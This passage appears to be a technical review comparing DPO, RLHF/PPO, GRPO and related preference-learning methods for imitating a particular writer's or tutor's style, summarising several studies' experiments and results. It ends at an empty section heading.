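In theory, DPO and RLHF should produce the same model. DPO's loss is derived from the objective that RLHF maximises, so if a tutoring company trained one model with each method on the same preference pairs, both should sound equally like the tutor. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, list the assumptions behind this claim. Preferences must follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the reward model and language model must be able to represent the true reward and the optimal probabilities exactly. Training must also have unlimited preference data and find the best possible solution. If the methods differ on style, at least one of these assumptions must fail. The most obvious candidate is unlimited data, since any author leaves a limited number of texts.

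### When the author's text is improbable

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the claim also depends on the reference model. (They are not the team behind the TACT tutoring experiments.) Their argument concerns the gap between two log-probabilities, that of the chosen reply minus that of the rejected one. The gap is positive when a model is more likely to write the chosen reply. The formula for RLHF's optimal model gives

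optimal gap = reference gap + (r(chosen) − r(rejected)) / β

Suppose the reference model gives the fractions tutor's question a log-probability of −40 and the reply that gives away the answer −25, a gap of −15. If the question's reward is higher by 1 and β is 0.1, training adds 10 to the gap, so the optimal gap is −5. The reference model was about 3.3 million times as likely to give the answer away as to ask the question. The optimal model is still about 148 times as likely, because with any larger change the KL penalty would grow by more than the reward.

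According to Yang, Zhang and colleagues, DPO and RLHF have the same objective only if the optimal gap is positive for every pair. Otherwise, they argue, RLHF settles at a negative gap while DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap rises.

The theorem seems wrong when stated this strongly. If many annotators label the fractions pair, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that 73% will choose the question. DPO's average loss over those labels is lowest at a gap of exactly −5, which is also RLHF's optimum. The result of Shi and colleagues also has no such condition on the reference model. DPO's loss has no minimum only when every label favours the same reply, and this is true whether the optimal gap is positive or negative. The reward-model loss has the same problem.

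Imitation data do have one-sided labels, however, because the author's reply is always the chosen one. For such data, the failure that Yang, Zhang and colleagues describe is more useful than their theorem. DPO's push on a pair weakens as the gap rises above its starting value, even if the rejected reply is still more likely. If the reference gap is −60 and β is 0.1, the push falls from 0.5 to 0.0025 by the time the two replies are equally likely. Training could easily stall before then, with a low loss and a model that is still more likely to give the answer away.

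Yang, Zhang and colleagues found that 45.5% of the pairs in one popular dataset violated their condition, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, as the reference. That is roughly the share of pairs whose rejected reply was already more probable under the reference model, because the reward term averaged only 0.20 while the reference gaps had a standard deviation of 46.69. Imitation pairs are likely to violate the condition more often. Lee and colleagues' rejected replies came from the average-tutor model that preference training started from, and a model usually assigns a higher probability to its own output than to a particular person's words.

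In a further experiment, Yang, Zhang and colleagues deliberately weakened the reference model by fine-tuning it on the rejected replies from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, then ran DPO on the rest. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges replies to user requests, DPO's length-adjusted win rate was between 15% and 18%. Their own method, which adds a margin to DPO's loss, scored between 24% and 28% from the same starting points. They trained no RLHF model, so the experiment cannot rank DPO against RLHF, but it does support fine-tuning on the author's texts before DPO.

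Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Reveal the Mystery of DPO*, also dispute that DPO and RLHF share an optimum. They compare DPO with a related loss calculated on replies sampled from the model during training, and argue that DPO's target is not the distribution given in the original DPO paper.

### Replies that appear in no pair

A second objection concerns replies the model could write that are absent from the preference data. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with three possible replies and one preference pair. The table applies this example to the fractions tutor.

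| | Asks the guiding question (chosen) | Gives the answer away (rejected) | Some third reply (in no pair) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A possible DPO result | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO result | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the chosen reply has probability a and the rejected reply has probability b, DPO's loss here is log(1 + (b/a)^β). The loss reaches its minimum of 0 whenever b is 0, however small a is. It is therefore the same for a model that asks the question every time and one that asks it a tenth of the time and otherwise writes something that no annotator has seen. PPO cannot produce the second model, because the KL penalty is infinite for a reply that the reference model never writes.

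This result depends heavily on the zero in the first row, but real language models give every reply some probability. Suppose the third reply's reference probability is 0.001. If the reward model scores it the same as the tutor's question, RLHF's optimal model writes it about 0.2% of the time. If the reward model overrates it by one point and β is 0.1, the figure is about 98%. The KL penalty protects against neglected replies only if the reward model doesn't make large mistakes about them.

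Xu and colleagues also tested the idea by training small networks on a toy problem with eight prompts and eight replies. Both DPO and the reward model overrated some replies that were missing from the preference data. DPO raised the probability of one such reply from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO kept these replies improbable and learned the right answers. For a style, the missing replies might include a caricature of the tutor or a bland message unlike either reply in any pair.

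### Limited models and limited data

Shi and colleagues compare RLHF and DPO when the language model, the reward model or both are too weak. If the reward model is good but the language model cannot represent the optimal probabilities, RLHF is at least as good as DPO and sometimes better. If the language model is capable but the reward model is weak, DPO has the advantage. When both are too weak, either method can do better. They tested this with versions of GPT-2 Large, using an online form of DPO. RLHF did better when they froze half of the language model's layers and supplied a perfect reward model, while DPO did better when they left the language model unrestricted and deliberately trained a weak reward model.

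Shi and colleagues also argue that RLHF needs fewer preference pairs. A reward model only has to score a finished reply, whereas DPO has to learn how much each token improves the likely score of the whole reply. After "Nearly!", for instance, the right probability for "What" depends on every way the sentence could continue. Suppose a reply has d measurable features, only k of them affect the preference, and there are n pairs. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which the reward model's error shrinks in proportion to k log d / n and DPO's in proportion to d / n. With 1,000 features of which 10 matter, and ignoring constants, DPO would need about 14 times as many pairs for the same error.

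That ratio comes from a theorem about two-token replies, and it assumes a reward model fitted with a technique that looks for a few important features, which ordinary reward models do not use. But Shi and colleagues found a similar pattern in an experiment with real safety preferences. As they cut the data from 9,000 pairs to 1,000, ordinary reward models increasingly outperformed DPO's implied rewards at predicting preferences.

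Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, offer a related explanation for RLHF's successes. They point out that passing preference data through a reward model can only lose information, and that sampling from the language model cannot create any. They find most support for the idea that reinforcement learning helps when good output is easier to recognise than to produce, because the simple reward model then narrows the search for a good language model.

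Surface style seems easier to recognise than to produce. Counting function words can be enough to tell two writers apart, and writing like either of them is surely harder. But a reward model that relies on function words would reward a model only for matching them. Recognising a good teaching move is more difficult, since the reward model would have to judge whether a particular tutor would give a particular student a hint at that point. RLHF's theoretical advantage is therefore probably largest for surface style, which is also the easiest to fake.

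### What the general comparisons found

Most comparisons of DPO and RLHF use tasks that don't target a particular person's style. Xu and colleagues found that PPO beat DPO throughout their experiments. They trained Llama 2 7B on 170,000 human comparisons of assistant replies and had GPT-4 judge the results. GPT-4 preferred PPO's reply 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, and the rest were ties. Iterative DPO, which repeatedly samples new replies and labels them with a reward model, narrowed the gap to 36% for PPO and 28% for DPO.

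The differences were much larger in programming. On competition problems, the SFT model solved 15.2%, PPO raised this to 22.4%, and DPO reduced it to zero, producing many meaningless snippets of code. A program either passes its tests or fails them, which gave PPO an almost perfect scorer, so the dialogue result is the better guide to style.

PPO's results also depended heavily on its settings. With batches of 64, it solved 18.0% of the easiest problems in another programming set, compared with 38.6% for the SFT model. Normalising the advantages, enlarging the batches and slowly updating the reference model raised PPO to 44.4%. When PPO loses a comparison, the result may therefore be due more to tuning than to the method.

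*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) compared the two methods by training Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model, on the same five preference datasets and scoring the results on 11 benchmarks. PPO scored 0.7 points higher than DPO on average. It was 2.9 points higher in coding, 2.3 in safety and 1.3 in reasoning, but 2.5 points lower in truthfulness. In instruction following, the category closest to style, it was only 0.1 points higher.

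The choice of data mattered far more. Across 14 datasets, models trained with DPO averaged between 51.5 and 61.0, against 56.8 for the SFT model. The researchers write that preference training seems most useful for chat abilities and "learning stylistic features", but they inferred this from gains in instruction following and truthfulness, without measuring style.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest of these comparisons, covering PPO, DPO, ORPO and KTO. All the models started from the same SFT version of LLaMA-7B and trained on a mixture of general instructions and safety examples. A larger model judged their replies against reference answers, on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of prompt. The researchers measured diversity by generating 16 replies to each prompt and calculating how much they differed.

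| Method | Harmful requests answered, on one unfamiliar test set | Conciseness compared with the SFT model | Variety of meaning compared with the SFT model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 91.4% | – | – |
| PPO | 0.4% | Often more concise | Lower |
| DPO | 2.6% | Often less concise | Lower |
| KTO | 37.1% | Often less concise | Lower |
| ORPO | 50.1% | Closest to the SFT model | Not lower |

Conciseness and variety directly affect style. A method that lengthens replies is poorly suited to imitating a tutor who writes eight words at a time, and a model with too little variety may turn a tutor's occasional habit into a constant one. The variety measure in the table compares sentence embeddings, which mostly reflect meaning. When Janiak and colleagues averaged it with two other measures, the methods had similar scores.

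The safety results reveal little about style, but they show how differently the methods generalise. ORPO's loss is mostly imitation, and its safety training carried over poorly to unfamiliar requests. If the same applied to teaching, an ORPO tutor trained on fractions might lose its voice when teaching geometry. However, the settings were less favourable to KTO. Janiak and colleagues trained it with a learning rate of 0.000001, a fifth of the rate its inventors recommend, so it may have learned less.

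### The author's text against the model's own

For imitation, the strongest argument for offline training is that the chosen replies can be the author's real words. DPO raises the probability of every token that distinguishes those replies from the rejected ones, including tokens that reflect habits nobody has described. In PPO, the author's sentences affect training only through the SFT stage and the reward model, which reduces each reply to one number. If the reward model hasn't learned that the tutor avoids the word "denominator", PPO can't learn it either.

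PPO can also only reinforce behaviour that turns up in the model's own sampled replies. If one in five of the SFT model's replies contains a guiding question, a batch of a few hundred will include plenty of examples. If only one in 100,000 does, PPO training may never sample one. DPO can learn from the tutor's question even if the model would not have written it.

Online sampling has the opposite strength because it brings the model's own bad habits into training, but correcting them depends on the reward model. A reward model trained on a tutor's messages and machine-written alternatives may learn to recognise general signs of human typing, such as missing capitals and small errors, rather than the tutor's own style. PPO would then teach the model to type carelessly, and its reward scores would rise throughout training.

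Xu and colleagues' safety experiments show that iterative DPO is a compromise. Ordinary DPO gave safe replies 55.4% of the time when it started from a general SFT model, and 71.8% when the SFT stage included safe replies from the preference data. Four rounds of iterative DPO raised this to 99.9%, level with PPO, but the replies were much less helpful than PPO's.

Iterative DPO can also drift from the author's style, because both replies in a new pair normally come from the model. A developer could instead keep the author's real reply as the chosen one and sample only the rejected one from the model. Xu and colleagues did something similar for programming problems that their model never solved, using a correct solution from the dataset as the chosen reply. Their models still did worse than the SFT model, so this approach may not work.

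### The pairs decide what the model learns

DPO and RLHF's reward model both learn from whatever separates the chosen replies from the rejected ones. In Xu and colleagues' safety experiments, for example, DPO produced safe replies 80.8% of the time after they removed the pairs in which both replies were unsafe. They then also removed the pairs in which both replies were safe, which had taught the model to prefer the more helpful one. With the same algorithm, the safety rate rose to 95.8%, but the helpfulness score fell from 2.46 to −2.86.

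Zhu (2026), in *Structured Style-Rewrite with Chain-of-Thought Planning for Low-Resource Character Dialogue*, used this effect deliberately. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, rewrote neutral Chinese sentences in the voice of one of eight fictional characters. It first wrote a reasoning trace, a short plan for applying the style, and then the rewritten sentence. Its prompt described the character's typical sentence structure and attitudes, and listed the character's favourite words (the "lexical signature").

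After an SFT stage, Zhu built preference pairs for DPO. Zhu generated the rejected replies by removing the lexical signature from the prompt and running the SFT model again. These replies kept the meaning of the neutral sentence but were stylistically bland. They are called hard negatives because they resemble the chosen replies in most respects apart from the feature to be learned. With an easy negative, such as a reply on the wrong topic, the model could tell the chosen and rejected replies apart without learning anything about the character's voice.

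DPO could also have told the replies apart by the plans in their reasoning traces and neglected the sentences, so Zhu copied the chosen reply's trace into the rejected one. Identical text at the start of both replies cancels out of DPO's gradient, which left only the rewritten sentences to learn from.

| Version | Similarity in meaning | Raw style score | Valid style score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.897 | 0.656 | 0.610 |
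| DPO with separate traces | 0.860 | 0.731 | 0.610 |
| DPO with a shared trace | 0.878 | 0.730 | 0.632 |

The raw style score measures how close a rewrite is to the character's typical position in a style embedding. The valid style score is the same, except that it is zero if the meaning has changed too much. Zhu concludes that sharing the trace directs learning towards the style of the output, but the raw scores do not support this, since they are almost identical with and without sharing. The rewrites preserved meaning better with sharing, which is still useful. The training records do suggest that DPO found a shortcut when the traces were separate, since it ranked every training pair correctly by step 60 and the average margin grew from 0.26 to 3.26 by step 220.

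The pairs also targeted vocabulary, which is near the surface of style. Retraining without the keywords and punctuation habits reduced the valid style score by 0.069, compared with 0.023 without the description of sentence structure and 0.025 without the description of attitude. A language-model judge rated the DPO version's consistency with the character at 3.14 out of 5, up from 2.79 before DPO, but a plain SFT model trained without the reasoning traces got 3.80. Five human annotators rated the DPO version more natural than plain SFT, by 2.83 to 2.60. They did not rate the version before DPO, so their preference could be due to other parts of the method.

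In one example, the DPO model had modest success with a neutral sentence in which the speaker has no special plans for the weekend and will keep training to get stronger. It added a few function words that made the sentence sound restrained, which suited the character. GLM-4.7, a much larger model working from a prompt, added alchemy and the power of rock, neither of which was in the original.

Zhu's experiment shows that DPO can target a particular feature of style, but Zhu did not train a PPO model, so the experiment does not show that DPO does this better than RLHF. Zhu also reports that the implied reward of the chosen replies fell during training, which means the model was becoming less likely to write them, as in the second of the two DPO cases earlier.

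An equivalent of Zhu's method for the fractions tutor would keep the tutor's wording but change the teaching move in some rejected replies, and keep the move but change the wording in others. A reward model trained on those pairs would benefit as much as DPO would. Any study that gives DPO carefully built pairs and RLHF a generic reward model therefore compares two datasets as well as two methods.

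### How length gets into the training signal

Length is one of the easiest differences for a model to learn, and DPO makes it easier because a reply's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios. A small change in every token's log-ratio therefore adds up to more in a longer reply.

Suppose the tutor's chosen reply has 12 tokens and a wordy rejected reply has 60. If training lowers the log-ratio of every token by 0.1, the replies' total log-ratios become −1.2 and −6. With a β of 0.1, the margin is 0.48 and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.482. The model has learned nothing about guiding questions, and it is only 30% as likely to write the tutor's reply as before.

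If the longer reply is the chosen one, raising every token's log-ratio by 0.1 produces the same margin. This makes the model more likely to continue at each point where the reply could have stopped, so its replies tend to get longer. ORPO largely avoids both shortcuts, because it averages over tokens and its SFT term penalises any fall in the chosen reply's probability. PPO's reward is a single number for the whole reply, so it doesn't automatically grow with each token, but a reward model can still learn that longer replies are usually preferred.

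Whether preference training makes replies longer or shorter depends on the data. Janiak and colleagues say that their instruction data generally favoured longer replies, and their DPO and KTO models were often less concise than the SFT model. An earlier PPO model trained on the same kind of instructions had also become wordy. Their own PPO model did not, which they suggest may be due to the safety examples they added. In Yang, Zhang and colleagues' tests, by contrast, DPO slightly shortened replies, from an average length of 1,972 to 1,896. A variant designed to separate length from quality averaged almost the same, at 1,895, while SimPO, which averages log-probabilities over tokens, reached 1,810.

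Formatting can enter training in the same way. If the rejected replies contain emoji and the tutor's do not, as in one of Lee and colleagues' pairs, the model can easily reduce the loss by dropping emoji.

The usual remedy is to match the two replies on the unwanted feature. Zhu discarded every pair whose length ratio was outside 0.6 to 1.5. This removes a distraction for a general assistant, but if a tutor writes 12 tokens where the model writes 60, the ratio is 0.2, and the filter would discard the pairs that show how brief the tutor is.

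## Which method better imitates an author's writing style?

The most direct evidence slightly favours DPO, but it is weak. In *Authorship Style Transfer with Policy Optimization*, Liu, Agarwal and May (2024) trained the same language model to rewrite texts in other people's styles using PPO, DPO and CPO, which is closely related to DPO. DPO and CPO both scored higher overall than PPO. However, PPO's training seems to have gone badly, and the scores came from the same tools that guided the training. Human readers noticed little difference in style between CPO's rewrites and those of a model with no preference training. Later experiments by other researchers compare DPO with SFT, GRPO or variants of DPO, not with PPO.

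### Paraphrasing and restoring

Authorship style transfer means rewriting a text in another author's style without changing its meaning. People rarely write the same thing in two styles, so Liu, Agarwal and May made their own training data. GPT-3.5 paraphrased each author's texts into neutral prose, and LLaMA-2-7B learned by SFT to turn the neutral versions back into the originals. To rewrite a new text, their system, ASTRAPOP, neutralises it and then rewrites the neutral version in another author's style.

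The experiments covered both individuals and groups. For individuals, a single model learned from two posts by each of 10,000 Reddit users, and its prompt contained five samples of the target user's writing. The groups were students with 11 different native languages who had written English exam essays on a shared set of topics. Each native language had its own model.

For the preference stage, the researchers gave each neutral text a new target author, so there was no correct rewrite to copy. Training relied instead on a reward:

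R = T + A − (LP^α − 1)

The toward reward, T, is the rewrite's similarity to the target author's writing, and the away reward, A, is 1 minus its similarity to the source author's writing. For Reddit users, the similarity came from LUAR, a style embedding. For native languages, it was the probability that a classifier assigned to the relevant language. The best native-language models used T without A.

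LP is a length penalty equal to exp(1 − shorter length / longer length), where the lengths are those of the rewrite and the source text. The researchers added it because some early models wrote little or nothing. An empty text presumably earned a good away reward, since it doesn't resemble the source author's writing. With their α of 0.5, a rewrite as long as the source loses nothing, one that is half as long loses 0.28, and an empty one loses 0.65.

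PPO applied this reward to new rewrites during training, while DPO and CPO trained offline on pairs of generated rewrites. DPO therefore had no text by the author to learn from at this stage, and all three methods could learn only what affected the style score.

### CPO

Contrastive preference optimisation (CPO) began as a method for machine translation. It drops DPO's reference model and adds the ordinary SFT loss on the chosen reply:

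CPO loss = −log σ(β × [log p(chosen) − log p(rejected)]) − log p(chosen)

DPO compares how much each reply's probability has changed since training began, while CPO compares the probabilities themselves. Suppose the chosen rewrite starts with a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one with −25, and β is 0.1. Once training makes the two equally likely, the weight on the pair's gradient has fallen from 0.5 to 0.18 in DPO, but only from 0.82 to 0.5 in CPO. CPO therefore continues to train more strongly on pairs in which the better text started out less likely than the worse one. The last term in CPO's loss serves the same purpose as the SFT term in ORPO.

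### The scores

| Target style | Method | Toward | Away | Meaning kept | Joint | Confusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit user | SFT | 0.137 | 0.707 | 0.754 | 0.484 | 0.32 |
| Reddit user | PPO | 0.147 | 0.773 | 0.729 | 0.495 | 0.48 |
| Reddit user | DPO | 0.164 | 0.748 | 0.733 | 0.507 | 0.44 |
| Reddit user | CPO | 0.165 | 0.752 | 0.726 | 0.505 | 0.46 |
| Native language | SFT | 0.286 | 0.785 | 0.917 | 0.659 | 0.300 |
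| Native language | PPO | 0.299 | 0.800 | 0.905 | 0.665 | 0.313 |
| Native language | DPO | 0.490 | 0.843 | 0.915 | 0.767 | 0.499 |
| Native language | CPO | 0.655 | 0.887 | 0.897 | 0.827 | 0.662 |

For Reddit users, the toward score is the fraction of the distance from the source author to the target author that the rewrites covered, and the away score measures how far they got from the source author. Confusion is the share of author pairs for which the rewrites ended up closer to the target than to the source. The native-language scores are similar but count the classifier's decisions. The joint score combines the first three columns:

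joint = toward^¼ × away^¼ × meaning^½

Liu, Agarwal and May appear to have swapped the formulas for toward and away when writing up the Reddit task. The formula they label "toward" measures distance from the source author, and the one they label "away" measures progress to the target. *AuthorMix* (Thillainathan, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a later study of style transfer, gives the correct toward formula. The columns in the earlier paper still seem to be labelled correctly, because its scores are higher for away than for toward, as they are in the later study, where neutral paraphrases scored 0.91 for away and 0.01 for toward. The joint score is unaffected because it treats the two measures alike.

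On Reddit, PPO beat DPO on the away and confusion scores, so DPO's higher joint score comes almost entirely from its toward score. This favours DPO for imitation, because a rewrite can move away from its source, and improve its confusion score by doing so, without getting much nearer to the target. But DPO's advantage on toward was small, and even CPO, the best of the three, covered only about a sixth of the distance to the target.

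### Why PPO may have done badly

The gap is much larger for native languages, where PPO hardly improved on SFT while CPO more than doubled its toward score. Liu, Agarwal and May did not tune the methods equally. They tried four values of β for DPO but only one KL coefficient (0.2) for PPO, and twice as many learning rates for CPO as for DPO or PPO.

The KL penalty alone probably doesn't explain PPO's result. Suppose the classifier gives a score of 1 to 30% of the SFT model's rewrites and 0 to the rest. Under the formula for RLHF's optimal model, a coefficient of 0.2 multiplies the weight of the good rewrites by exp(1/0.2), or about 148, so the optimal model would write them about 98% of the time. Real scores are less clear-cut, but PPO seems to have stopped far short of what its objective allowed. Small batches may be one reason. The researchers tried batches of 8, 16 and 32, and in Xu and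 colleagues' programming experiments, PPO did much worse than the SFT model even with batches of 64.

PPO was also sensitive to the reward. On Reddit, using only the toward reward with the length penalty reduced PPO's joint score to 0.480, slightly below SFT, while DPO still reached 0.500.

Each model was trained only once. The researchers tested for statistical significance by resampling the test texts, which doesn't show how much the scores would change if they repeated the training. On Reddit, even DPO's lead of 0.002 over CPO was statistically significant in these tests. The results are therefore good evidence that these DPO and CPO models outscored this PPO model, but much weaker evidence about the methods in general.

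### What human readers noticed

LUAR and the classifier supplied both the rewards and the style scores, but Liu, Agarwal and May ran a human study that offers a partial check. Readers saw three examples each of the source and target styles and decided which style a rewrite matched. The study covered native-language style, with ten rewrites per target language from each of four systems, including CPO but not PPO or DPO.

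| System | Classifier's confusion score | Readers choosing the target style | Meaning kept, rated from 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.300 | 51.6% | 1.267 |
| CPO | 0.662 | 53.7% | 1.018 |
| STEER, an earlier system using reinforcement learning | 0.348 | 69.0% | 1.279 |
| STYLL, which only prompts a model | 0.227 | 62.2% | 0.955 |

Guessing would give 50%. No difference in style between the systems was statistically significant, but readers find this task hard, so the study could easily have missed a real improvement. Still, the classifier scored CPO more than twice as high as SFT, while readers scored it only two points higher. Readers also judged that CPO changed the meaning significantly more than SFT or STEER did.

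One published example suggests that CPO learned features from the surface layer of style. The target sample contains misspellings such as "traviling" and "alot", has no capital letters and puts a space before each comma. CPO's rewrite of an essay about advertising copies all of this, with misspellings such as "advertisment", "custumers" and "alot", while the other systems copy none of it. These features are arguably one student's careless typing, whereas the target was supposed to be the English of everyone who shares that student's native language.

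### GRPO against DPO on novelists

Thillainathan and colleagues also compared DPO with reinforcement learning, but they used GRPO instead of PPO. They retrained ASTRAPOP on LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct with 2,000 passages by each of ten writers, including Jane Austen and Mark Twain. They had it rewrite sentences in the styles of ten other writers, such as Agatha Christie and F. Scott Fitzgerald.

The researchers gave each version two scores. The main joint score used the same style embedding and test of meaning as GRPO's reward. The held-out score used different tools, including a style embedding they had trained to recognise authors even when the topic changed.

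| Version | Main joint score | Held-out joint score |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral paraphrase, with no target style | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| SFT | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| DPO | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| GRPO | 0.30 | 0.39 |

DPO and GRPO tied with each other and with SFT on the main score. GRPO barely improved even on the measure it was trained to maximise. DPO was clearly ahead on the held-out score, and it kept its lead over SFT with another base model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, scoring 0.44 to SFT's 0.34.

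The held-out score is lenient, however, since neutral paraphrases scored as well on it as GRPO did. Thillainathan and colleagues intended to change only the optimiser, but they may have changed the reward too, because GRPO's reward had a term for meaning that the original ASTRAPOP reward lacked. Human raters matched the DPO version's rewrites to the target author 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, but they did not see the GRPO version.

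What was trained made a bigger difference than whether DPO or GRPO was used. AuthorMix, the researchers' own system, first trains a separate adapter (a small set of added weights) for each of the ten well-documented writers. To imitate a new author, it picks the four most similar writers and uses GRPO to learn only 128 numbers, which set how strongly to apply each writer's adapter at each layer of the model. This system scored 0.34 on the main measure and 0.50 on the held-out one, mostly because it preserved meaning much better. Training so few numbers is less likely to damage the model's general command of language.

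In a smaller test on two target authors, a model rewarded only for preserving meaning learned to return nearly the same sentence. Rewarding only style produced a worse style score than rewarding both style and meaning (a toward score of 0.11 compared with 0.15), presumably because the model began producing bad rewrites that also sounded less like the target.

Even the better system's successes can be shallow. Fitzgerald's samples include speakers who exclaim "triumphantly" and suggest "nonchalantly". In the source, a character called Ethelberta says that she cannot and will not do something, and AuthorMix has her declare it "firmly". The DPO version of ASTRAPOP adds no adverb, but it changes her meaning by having her say that she doesn't want to do it.

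### Scoring too much like Austen

GRPO can produce far higher style scores than these. In *Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Bahja and colleagues (2025) trained a model with eight billion parameters to write stories of about 1,500 words in the style of one novel each by Austen, Twain, Hardy and Dickens. They first trained a judge to tell whether two passages share an author. The judge's similarity score made up 60% of the reward, and the rest was for story quality, length and a proper ending.

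The trained models averaged 0.984 for Austen, 0.962 for Twain, 0.819 for Hardy and 0.807 for Dickens. The best of the much larger models that were only prompted scored between 0.370 and 0.663. The same judge set the reward and did the scoring, so some of this advantage was to be expected.

The scale gives another reason for doubt. A score of 1 corresponds to the 75th percentile of similarity between genuine passages by one author, so most genuine pairs score below 1. The average Austen imitation was thus closer to its reference passage than two real passages by one author usually are to each other. This may be partly because each model imitated a single book, whereas the genuine pairs came from different books. But a model that overuses an author's most recognisable features would get the same result. The researchers acknowledge that the judge may still respond to shared vocabulary and subject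 matter, and that training on only 50 plots can encourage repeated devices such as similar openings. They also say the models struggled with the French phrases in *A Tale of Two Cities* and the dialect in *Tess of the d'Urbervilles*, problems a reader would probably notice.

Liu, Bahja and colleagues chose GRPO partly because DPO needs pairs of accepted and rejected texts and partly because they expected GRPO to allow more varied stories. They did not train a DPO or PPO model, so their results cannot show that GRPO was the better choice.

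### Learning from a few demonstrations

Most people who want a model to write like them don't have thousands of texts to offer. Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024) designed DITTO for this situation in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*. It needs only a handful of texts by the author and, unlike ASTRAPOP, uses them as the chosen replies.

1. **Fine-tuning.** The model, Mistral 7B Instruct, gets a short round of SFT on the author's texts.
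2. **Sampling.** It writes several texts of its own for each of the author's prompts.
3. **Ranking.** DITTO assumes that the author's text is better than any of the model's, and that the model's recent texts are better than its earlier ones.
4. **Training.** DPO trains on pairs from this ranking. In 70% of them the author's text beats a current sample, in 20% it beats an older sample, and in 10% a newer sample beats an older one.
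5. **Repeating.** The updated model writes new samples, which join the ranking.

DITTO can produce many pairs from seven texts this way, and the rejected replies continue to reflect the model's current faults. It is thus an online form of DPO that needs no reward model.

Shaikh and colleagues tested DITTO on emails, blog posts and news articles by 20 authors, training on seven texts by each. GPT-4 compared pairs of generated texts and chose the one closer to a real text by the author. DITTO won 77% of its comparisons with the other methods on average. SFT won 65%, and GPT-4 itself, with the seven texts in its prompt, won 59%. The results varied a lot between authors. For example, DITTO came first for only five of the ten who wrote emails or blog posts.

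A user study with 16 people gives better evidence, because the judges were the writers themselves. Each participant supplied four emails and then made blind comparisons of new ones. DITTO's emails won 68.8% of their comparisons, compared with 55.5% for SFT, 51.6% for GPT-4 with examples, and 46.9% for GPT-4 with prompts the participants wrote. DITTO may have done well partly because its emails sounded less like a chatbot, rather than more like a particular person. GPT-4's emails contained far more stock phrases, such as "hope this message finds you well", which many people dislike.

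DITTO's win rate on the emails and blog posts fell from 70.1% to 57.3% when the researchers sampled all the rejected replies at the start instead of throughout training. Updating the reference model each round reduced the win rate to 45.8%, probably because the model then overfitted to the few texts available. Extra texts by the author helped less and less. Compared with a single text, three improved the win rate by 11.9% and seven by 15.4%.

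By contrast, Shaikh and colleagues say that the exact choice of preference algorithm had little effect, and name KTO as one that could replace DPO. They give no figures for this, and they did not train a PPO model.

### KTO and ORPO

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give figures for KTO and ORPO in *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*. They trained LLaMA-2-7B to write Amazon reviews as particular customers would, and scored each generated review on how much wording it shared with the customer's real one.

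| Method | Shared words, film and TV reviews | Longest shared sequence, film and TV reviews | Shared words, music reviews | Longest shared sequence, music reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.355 | 0.154 | 0.371 | 0.165 |
| KTO | 0.352 | 0.156 | 0.364 | 0.166 |
| ORPO | 0.345 | 0.153 | 0.354 | 0.164 |
| CPO | 0.320 | 0.137 | 0.359 | 0.159 |

Jin and colleagues conclude that DPO performs best, but its lead over KTO and ORPO is tiny, and KTO is slightly ahead on the longest shared sequence. CPO, which did so well on native-language style, does worst on three of the four measures. None of the four separates the effect of a customer's style from that of the product under review. Jin and colleagues also did not test a PPO model.

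In their main experiments, DPO training after SFT lowered scores on three of the four tasks. The training pairs used the user's real text as the chosen reply and the base model's attempt as the rejected one. On abstracts of scientific papers, the shared-word score dropped from 0.367 after SFT to 0.249 after DPO. The abstracts were also worse in quality: GPT-5 rated five from the DPO model between 2 and 4 out of 10, and those from the SFT model between 6 and 8. One DPO abstract is a long, barely coherent string of computer-vision jargon.

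DITTO also trained with the author's text as the chosen reply, and it succeeded. One difference is that its rejected replies came from the current model and changed as the model improved. A fixed set of texts from the base model is easier to tell apart from the author's writing, so it teaches DPO less about the author. The learning rate may have made this worse. Jin and colleagues used 0.00005, 50 times the default in the original DPO paper, although they trained adapters, for which researchers often use higher rates.

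On book reviews, DPO's shared-word score rose from 0.332 to 0.360 when only the rejected replies were changed, from machine-written reviews to real reviews by other customers. Using human-written rejected replies also makes sense for imitation, because the model cannot tell two human texts apart just by learning to sound human.

Jin and colleagues had more success when they had the model write ten candidates, scored each on its word overlap with the user's real text, and built a DPO pair from a high scorer and a low scorer. This method beat SFT on all four tasks, reaching 0.448 on the abstracts. But they used word overlap both to select the pairs and to measure success, so the gain is not good evidence that the method imitates style better.

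### Characters who change

A fictional character's voice can change over the course of a story, so it is harder to imitate than a fixed set of habits. *ArcANE* (2026) tests whether role-playing models stay in character at the right point in the plot. Adding DPO after SFT improved the answers to 940 of 1,750 test questions and made 702 worse, with an average gain of 1.89 points. In the better cases, the DPO model followed the character's development. For example, one knight dropped his chivalrous manner once he had reached the repentant part of his story.

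DPO also made the characters speak alike, in compressed first-person monologues about their inner lives. This suited most of them but not Hagrid, the half-giant from the Harry Potter books, whose talk is expansive and usually involves other people. In a sample of 180 answers, he was the only character for whom the change did more harm than good. A high average score can therefore hide the fact that a model has learned one voice for everybody, which does the most harm to the characters who sound least like the rest.

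Researchers also use reinforcement learning for role-play. *CRPO* (2026) adapts GRPO to fictional characters and tests it on CharacterBench, which checks qualities such as whether a character's behaviour, knowledge and emotions fit its description. A model could pass those checks without matching the way the character speaks.

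## Which method better produces a teaching voice?

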